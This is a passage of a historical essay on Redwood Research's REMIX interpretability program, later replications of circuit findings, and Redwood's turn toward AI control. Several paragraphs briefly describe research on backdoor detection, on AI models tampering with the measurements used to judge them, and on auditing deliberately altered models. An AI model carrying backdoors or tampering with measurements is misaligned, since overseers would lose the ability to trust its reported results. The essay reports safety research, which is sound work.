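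There is no sign that REMIX participants wrote this paper. All four authors list Redwood as their affiliation, and the paper does not mention the program. Chris MacLeod worked on the REMIX curriculum, according to his profile on the website of FAR.AI, a research organization. Aryaman Arora lists an internship at Redwood on his own site. He and Lucas Sato used university email addresses, which is equally consistent with an internship and with taking part in REMIX.

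### Later checks on the greater-than circuit

Finding a circuit by hand takes many rounds of patching. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They wrote that the work would not have been possible without Redwood's support through REMIX, and thanked Oliver Hayman for an earlier prototype from the program. The paper does not identify which of its authors, if any, were participants.

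ACDC starts with every connection in the model and works backward from the output. One at a time, it replaces each connection's value with the value from a contrasting input and measures how much further the model's output probabilities shift. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, the algorithm deletes the connection. One run on the IOI task took eight minutes on a single graphics processor and kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found.

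On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. All 68 belonged to the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. Conmy and colleagues' version of that circuit has 262 connections, so ACDC recovered about a quarter of them.

This agreement is weaker than it looks. ACDC used the same kind of patching and sentences from the same dataset, so it could repeat the original study's mistakes. Its results also depended heavily on the measure it used. With the probability difference, the measure in the successful run, it scored only 0.461 across a range of thresholds at telling the circuit's connections from the rest, where guessing would score about 0.5. A more general measure of change in the output raised the score to 0.853. ACDC also tended to miss components that work against the right answer, such as the negative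 name movers in the IOI circuit.

The interpretability company Goodfire carried out a more independent check in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. It used a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that learns to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs. The transcoder uses many features, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers hope each will be easier to interpret than a neuron. Goodfire trained one with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. It then picked out the features that contributed most to the model's answers for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and examined how they behaved with about 100 other start years.

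Many of the most influential features favored large numbers, and some of these were active in text about dates, prices and measurements. That broadly supports the original account. But the features were less tidy than the neurons in MLP 10. The strongest contributor to the answer "18" favored years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it could promote 62 after 90. Another contributed only when the start year was 11, which looks more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison.

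Goodfire also found features with no counterpart in the earlier study. One favored multiples of five. Another made even numbers more likely after odd start years. Outside this task, that second feature was most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons".

The narrow features fit the lookup-table reading, but Goodfire selected features using only the 1711 sentence, which favors any that respond to 11 in particular. Goodfire suggested that combining many sentences might produce a cleaner circuit, closer to the original. The transcoder is also an imperfect copy, with a token accuracy of 59%, which may explain some of the untidiness.

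### Traces of the other projects

Other REMIX projects left little record. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Redwood, had been holding advising calls with several REMIX teams and published a recording of one as an experiment, titled *Mech Interp Project Advising Call*. In it he advises Tessa Barton and Kushal Jain, who were studying memorization in GPT-2 small. Their work was still in progress, and no paper on the project has surfaced.

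Another group looked at a problem in the board game Go related to counting liberties, the empty points next to a group of stones. Stones with no liberties left are captured. Haoxing Du, who had answered contributors to Redwood's request for behaviors, mentioned the project in an online comment about an attack that defeats strong Go programs. Du wrote that the group "didn't get very far", but thought it was probably not that hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works.

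Participants' own accounts are just as scarce. After finishing the month, one participant praised the experience, writing that it had shown them how life can sometimes be ten times better, but the remark contains nothing about the research.

Four projects appear in the public record: greater-than, the prototype for automated circuit search, memorization and Go. Only the first two led to papers. Redwood had expected to accept at least 30 participants, enough for ten projects in groups of three, so most of what participants found was probably never published.

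## Why Redwood left this line of research, December 2022 to 2026

Redwood's leaders had begun to doubt this research by the time most participants were due to arrive. In the Redwood Research podcast, Shlegeris dates his change of mind to "something like December 2022". He recalls wondering, during the program's week-long vacation, whether mechanistic interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort. He grew more skeptical as he thought about what it means to understand a model. Greenblatt puts the change earlier: "Certainly prior to REMIX we were already much more pessimistic."

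The two memories are consistent if Redwood kept to its plan to bring a few people in early and the main group in January. But both men were speaking about three years later, and Redwood was more hopeful in its call for applications from late October 2022. It wrote that it was excited about recent advances and wanted to scale up its methods. Either the pessimism grew within about two months or the call understated it. Some evidence from the time comes from critics of Redwood, who wrote in March 2023 that it did not intend to pursue the agenda beyond the next six months.

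### Low scores for trusted explanations

Redwood had used causal scrubbing to test a variety of explanations that researchers had proposed over the years. Shlegeris recalls that the scores were unimpressive, which shook Redwood's researchers a little because they had thought some of the explanations were good. Greenblatt felt somewhat misled by the literature, which had given him the impression that researchers understood more than they did. He acknowledges that Redwood may not have read the papers carefully enough.

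Redwood's own IOI paper drew a similar complaint in peer review. The conference's program chairs asked for a more critical discussion of its limitations and told the researchers to justify their claims or tone them down.

One of the paper's authors later ran causal scrubbing on the IOI circuit as part of their work at Redwood, and posted the results in an online comment. The first test scrubbed every attention head outside the circuit. Within the circuit, it kept only the connections in the paper's diagram, treating queries, keys, values and positions separately. It did not scrub the MLPs along those connections, because explaining them was outside the paper's scope. The second test kept only direct interactions between the circuit's heads. It was more lenient about how information from the tokens first reached the circuit, allowing some paths through any attention head or MLP.

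| Test of the IOI circuit | Share of the logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| Knockouts in the original paper | 87% |
| Causal scrubbing with the MLPs left intact | 50% |
| Causal scrubbing with only direct interactions between heads | 22% |

The 50% result is the fairest test of what the paper claimed. Some of the drop from 87% may come from noise, because knockouts insert averages, while causal scrubbing inserts values from other real inputs. The knockouts also let the circuit's heads influence one another by any route, including routes missing from the diagram. The further drop to 22% suggests that much of what the heads pass to one another goes through MLPs that nobody had explained.

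The results also varied widely from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points in the first test. If the spread was roughly normal, the scrubbed model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in about one sentence in five. The intact model did so in fewer than one in a hundred.

The results are good evidence that the published account left out a lot, but a low score doesn't mean the circuit is wrong. Redwood had raised the score of its induction heads explanation from 35% to 89% by revising it, and the comment reports only these two versions of the IOI hypothesis.

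### "Is" or "was"

Greenblatt had meanwhile been studying how language models with two to four layers predict whether the next word will be "is" or "was". Redwood never published most of this work, so almost everything publicly known about it comes from the podcast.

The circuits that Redwood published were open to the streetlight objection, because the researchers had picked behaviors that looked easy to explain. Greenblatt picked the choice between "is" and "was" more or less at random from the behaviors that matter a lot to a model's performance. This choice accounts for a relatively large part of a small model's loss, and almost anything in the preceding text might help predict the right word.

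He tried to rewrite the model's preference as a sum:

preference for "was" over "is" = effects of single words + effects of pairs + effects of triples + …

The first group of terms covers what each earlier word does on its own, and the later groups adjust for combinations of words. Greenblatt plotted these terms, read an enormous amount of web text to see what drove them, and looked for terms he could simplify or drop. The calculations soon required a great deal of computation, and Redwood wrote a lot of code to make them feasible. The method worked better on specially built models that used polynomials, where he got "moderately far".

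He found many small heuristics. For example, a model might attend slightly more to a capitalized word, while another component subtracted part of an effect. He could list these rules individually but found no compact way to describe them all. The only obvious way to reproduce the model's predictions was to train another model.

Greenblatt came to believe that researchers often change one mechanism, see the expected effect and conclude that they have found how the model does something. They may have found only one of the ways it does this, and perhaps not the most important one. He thinks they should always ask what fraction of the behavior their mechanism explains.

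This study addresses the streetlight objection more directly than anything Redwood published, but outsiders can't check it. Greenblatt says he has forgotten many of the details and did "so many things that were kind of dumb". He also warns that the results may not fully transfer to larger models, though he thinks greater size mostly doesn't make the problem easier.

He and Shlegeris suggest why networks might be hard to explain. Proteins are useful units for understanding a cell because a protein's parts interact far more with each other than with anything else. The two doubt that a network's internal values form clusters like that. If they don't, any description simpler than the network's own arithmetic will lose a lot of information. This is only an analogy, and the IOI and greater-than circuits show that some behaviors have at least partial structure. Greenblatt accepts that such structure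 might emerge more widely.

### Easier ways to the same end

Redwood also reconsidered what it wanted explanations for. Its researchers tried to list the problems that required looking inside a model. Even for those problems, the best first project often did not need an explanation that a person could understand.

In the first half of 2023, Redwood looked for tasks where access to a model's internals would beat black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs. One project tried to detect backdoors, hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off. Redwood started with complicated methods, some related to causal scrubbing, and was slow to discover that simple baselines did better. It also built a benchmark for detecting measurement tampering, in which an AI interferes with the measurements people use to judge its actions. Greenblatt had expected to learn something by refining methods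 on this benchmark, but very simple ones worked best too.

He sees the same pattern in Anthropic's later work on auditing games, in which researchers try to discover what is wrong with a model that their colleagues have deliberately altered. The successful teams noticed individual active features, without needing a detailed account of how the model worked. Greenblatt thinks that weak, quickly built tools would plausibly have worked in every case so far.

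That is a serious objection to spending months on a single circuit, but the evidence for it has limits. As Greenblatt says, it is hard to show that a complicated method beats a simple one without a very good benchmark. He calls the models Redwood used "very dumb", and Shlegeris now thinks the settings were weird and abstract. A simple method's success in those settings is weak evidence that it would catch a capable model that was trying to hide something.

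### The critique of March 2023

The critics who reported Redwood's change of plan were anonymous. They said they included two technical AI safety researchers, one with more than four years of experience. They had shown Redwood a draft of their critique. Most of the long critique concerned Redwood's funding, management and research output, but they also made two charges about REMIX.

They had gathered from conversations that many REMIX projects had too little research mentoring and failed in ways that Redwood could have predicted and avoided. They also questioned whether the program had been justified, given that Redwood was about to drop the agenda. In a later comment, they estimated that as much as 25–30% of Redwood's spending had gone to scaling up projects, including REMIX, before Redwood had a clear research agenda. They did not say how much of that went to REMIX. They put the number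 of participants at 30 to 50, the same range as in the call, so this may be the planned number rather than a count.

Thomas replied for Redwood that trying to grow too quickly was probably its most important mistake so far. Two people at its main funder, Open Philanthropy, had warned him about this several times. He regretted that fast growth had given some people who worked at Redwood an unexpectedly bad experience. He defended causal scrubbing as Redwood's most significant output but did not respond to the specific criticisms of REMIX.

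One commenter in the discussion, who worked at ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote that Redwood's bootcamps, REMIX and pool of applicants had been the group's largest source of hires, supplying three employees and two people on trial. The commenter did not say how many came through REMIX, and disclosed a close social connection to Redwood. The commenter also called Redwood "often low-management", which gives some support to the criticism of its mentoring.

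The critics recommended hiring more senior machine learning researchers. Another commenter agreed that Redwood should give machine learning experience more priority in hiring, but felt this much less strongly about its interpretability work. The commenter argued that ordinary machine learning experience often helps little in interpretability, and that people can even pick up bad research taste from it. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, objected that any ambitious project can look doomed in hindsight. He was defending the adversarial training project, but his objection applies equally to calling REMIX's failures predictable.

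Redwood had promised a fair amount of guidance, telling a prospective applicant that its staff would direct the research by default and that nobody needed to bring a plan. An intern supervised the greater-than project, which produced a good paper. Nanda advised several teams from outside and wrote that detailed feedback from someone more experienced is among the best ways to improve at research. His calls gave those teams experienced advice, but may also be a sign that the teams weren't getting enough of it from Redwood. The mentoring charge is plausible, but the public evidence is too thin to establish it. Most projects left no public record, so outsiders can't count the failures or tell what caused them.

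The criticism of REMIX's timing is stronger. Redwood also wanted to use REMIX to train and hire people, which would be useful even if the agenda failed, and it had always meant to learn whether its techniques worked. But if its leaders already had serious doubts from their own research, REMIX was a costly way to confirm them. In the podcast, neither Shlegeris nor Greenblatt says that the participants' findings changed his mind. There is no public information on whether Redwood told participants about its doubts before they came.

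### What Redwood concluded

Redwood does not appear to have published a review of REMIX. In the podcast, Shlegeris and Greenblatt mention the program only in passing and don't judge its mentoring, its results or its cost. Thomas's regret about growing too fast is the closest thing to a public lesson about it.

Greenblatt also thinks many projects go faster when a few people take full responsibility for them, because large teams spend time waiting for one another. His example is a later Redwood paper that an average of two or three people completed in about four months. This is close to the opposite lesson from REMIX, which was supposed to give Redwood practice for a huge collaboration. He concedes, though, that his approach can be inefficient for a big project.

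Both men are much more explicit about interpretability in general. Shlegeris thinks Redwood should have behaved like biologists with the first microscope, looking at many things and reporting whatever was interesting. It could have started with the simplest experiments nobody had run and moved on to harder ones. Instead it spent much of its time inventing methods and testing them a little. Greenblatt blames many of the mistakes on poor judgment about how to build a quick first version of a project and when to give up on it.

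When Greenblatt suggests that "not do interpretability" might have been the right choice, Shlegeris agrees. He would rather have spent the time working out how AI development was likely to go and what a safety plan should contain. He believes this would have led Redwood to quite different research sooner.

This is a judgment about how Redwood should have used its time. Shlegeris still considers interpretability worthwhile, though for different reasons than in 2021. He thinks Redwood's strength is handling messy trade-offs, such as what to do when resources are short and an AI company is moving fast and behaving recklessly. He admits that he and Greenblatt were more negative about interpretability than most. They had really hoped to explain "is" and "was", and it annoyed them that they couldn't. Greenblatt now wonders whether Redwood has overcorrected and become too reluctant to try ambitious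 research.

Redwood's main focus became AI control, the study of safeguards meant to work even if a model is misaligned. It does not appear to have run REMIX again, and newcomers have since joined its projects in smaller numbers. Fellows from MATS, a program that matches new researchers with mentors, worked on one of its control papers. Thomas advertised the Astra fellowship and a program for visiting researchers at Constellation, the Berkeley office that Redwood had been running.

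### The researchers who stayed

Several people behind the work in and around REMIX continued interpretability research elsewhere. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill of the path patching paper, Adrià Garriga-Alonso of the causal scrubbing work and Arthur Conmy of ACDC co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), by which time they were at Apollo Research, FAR AI and Google DeepMind respectively. They knew the weaknesses of circuit explanations as well as almost anyone, so the evidence that discouraged Redwood did not lead everyone to the same conclusion.

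Nanda, who now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has also given up hope of fully reverse-engineering a model. He thinks models are too complicated and messy for interpretability to guarantee that one is not deceptive, though no other approach can guarantee this either. He now sees a high chance that the field will matter moderately, where he once saw a low chance that it would matter enormously. Even a partial understanding, he argues, can help people evaluate a model, monitor it and investigate what went wrong after a failure.

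That is a good answer to anyone who demands a complete explanation, but it doesn't address Redwood's point about simple baselines. Partial understanding is worth the effort only if it reveals something a simpler method would miss.

Another researcher, who worked on a method called sparse feature circuits, addressed that problem. In April 2024 this researcher argued mainly that even a poor understanding of a model might already be enough for useful safety applications, if people looked for the right ones, and saw this as a reason to use the existing tools. Greenblatt similarly thinks the auditing games required little understanding, but he takes that as a reason to doubt the value of deep investigations.

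By 2026 the two sides were closer than Shlegeris's verdict suggests. Greenblatt says that he and Nanda mostly agree. He disagrees with people, particularly at Anthropic, who he believes have expected interpretability to solve most or all safety problems. He thinks this is very unlikely at the field's historical rate of progress, and he worries that the expectation has distorted Anthropic's plans.

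Greenblatt also wants more research on models' internals that is less mechanistic. Future models may do much of their reasoning in long lists of numbers instead of words. He would like researchers to train a decoder that translates such reasoning into something people can read, without first explaining every component that produced it. He also proposes studying how models make decisions in pursuit of goals, which he compares to learning how crows make decisions without knowing how their neurons work.
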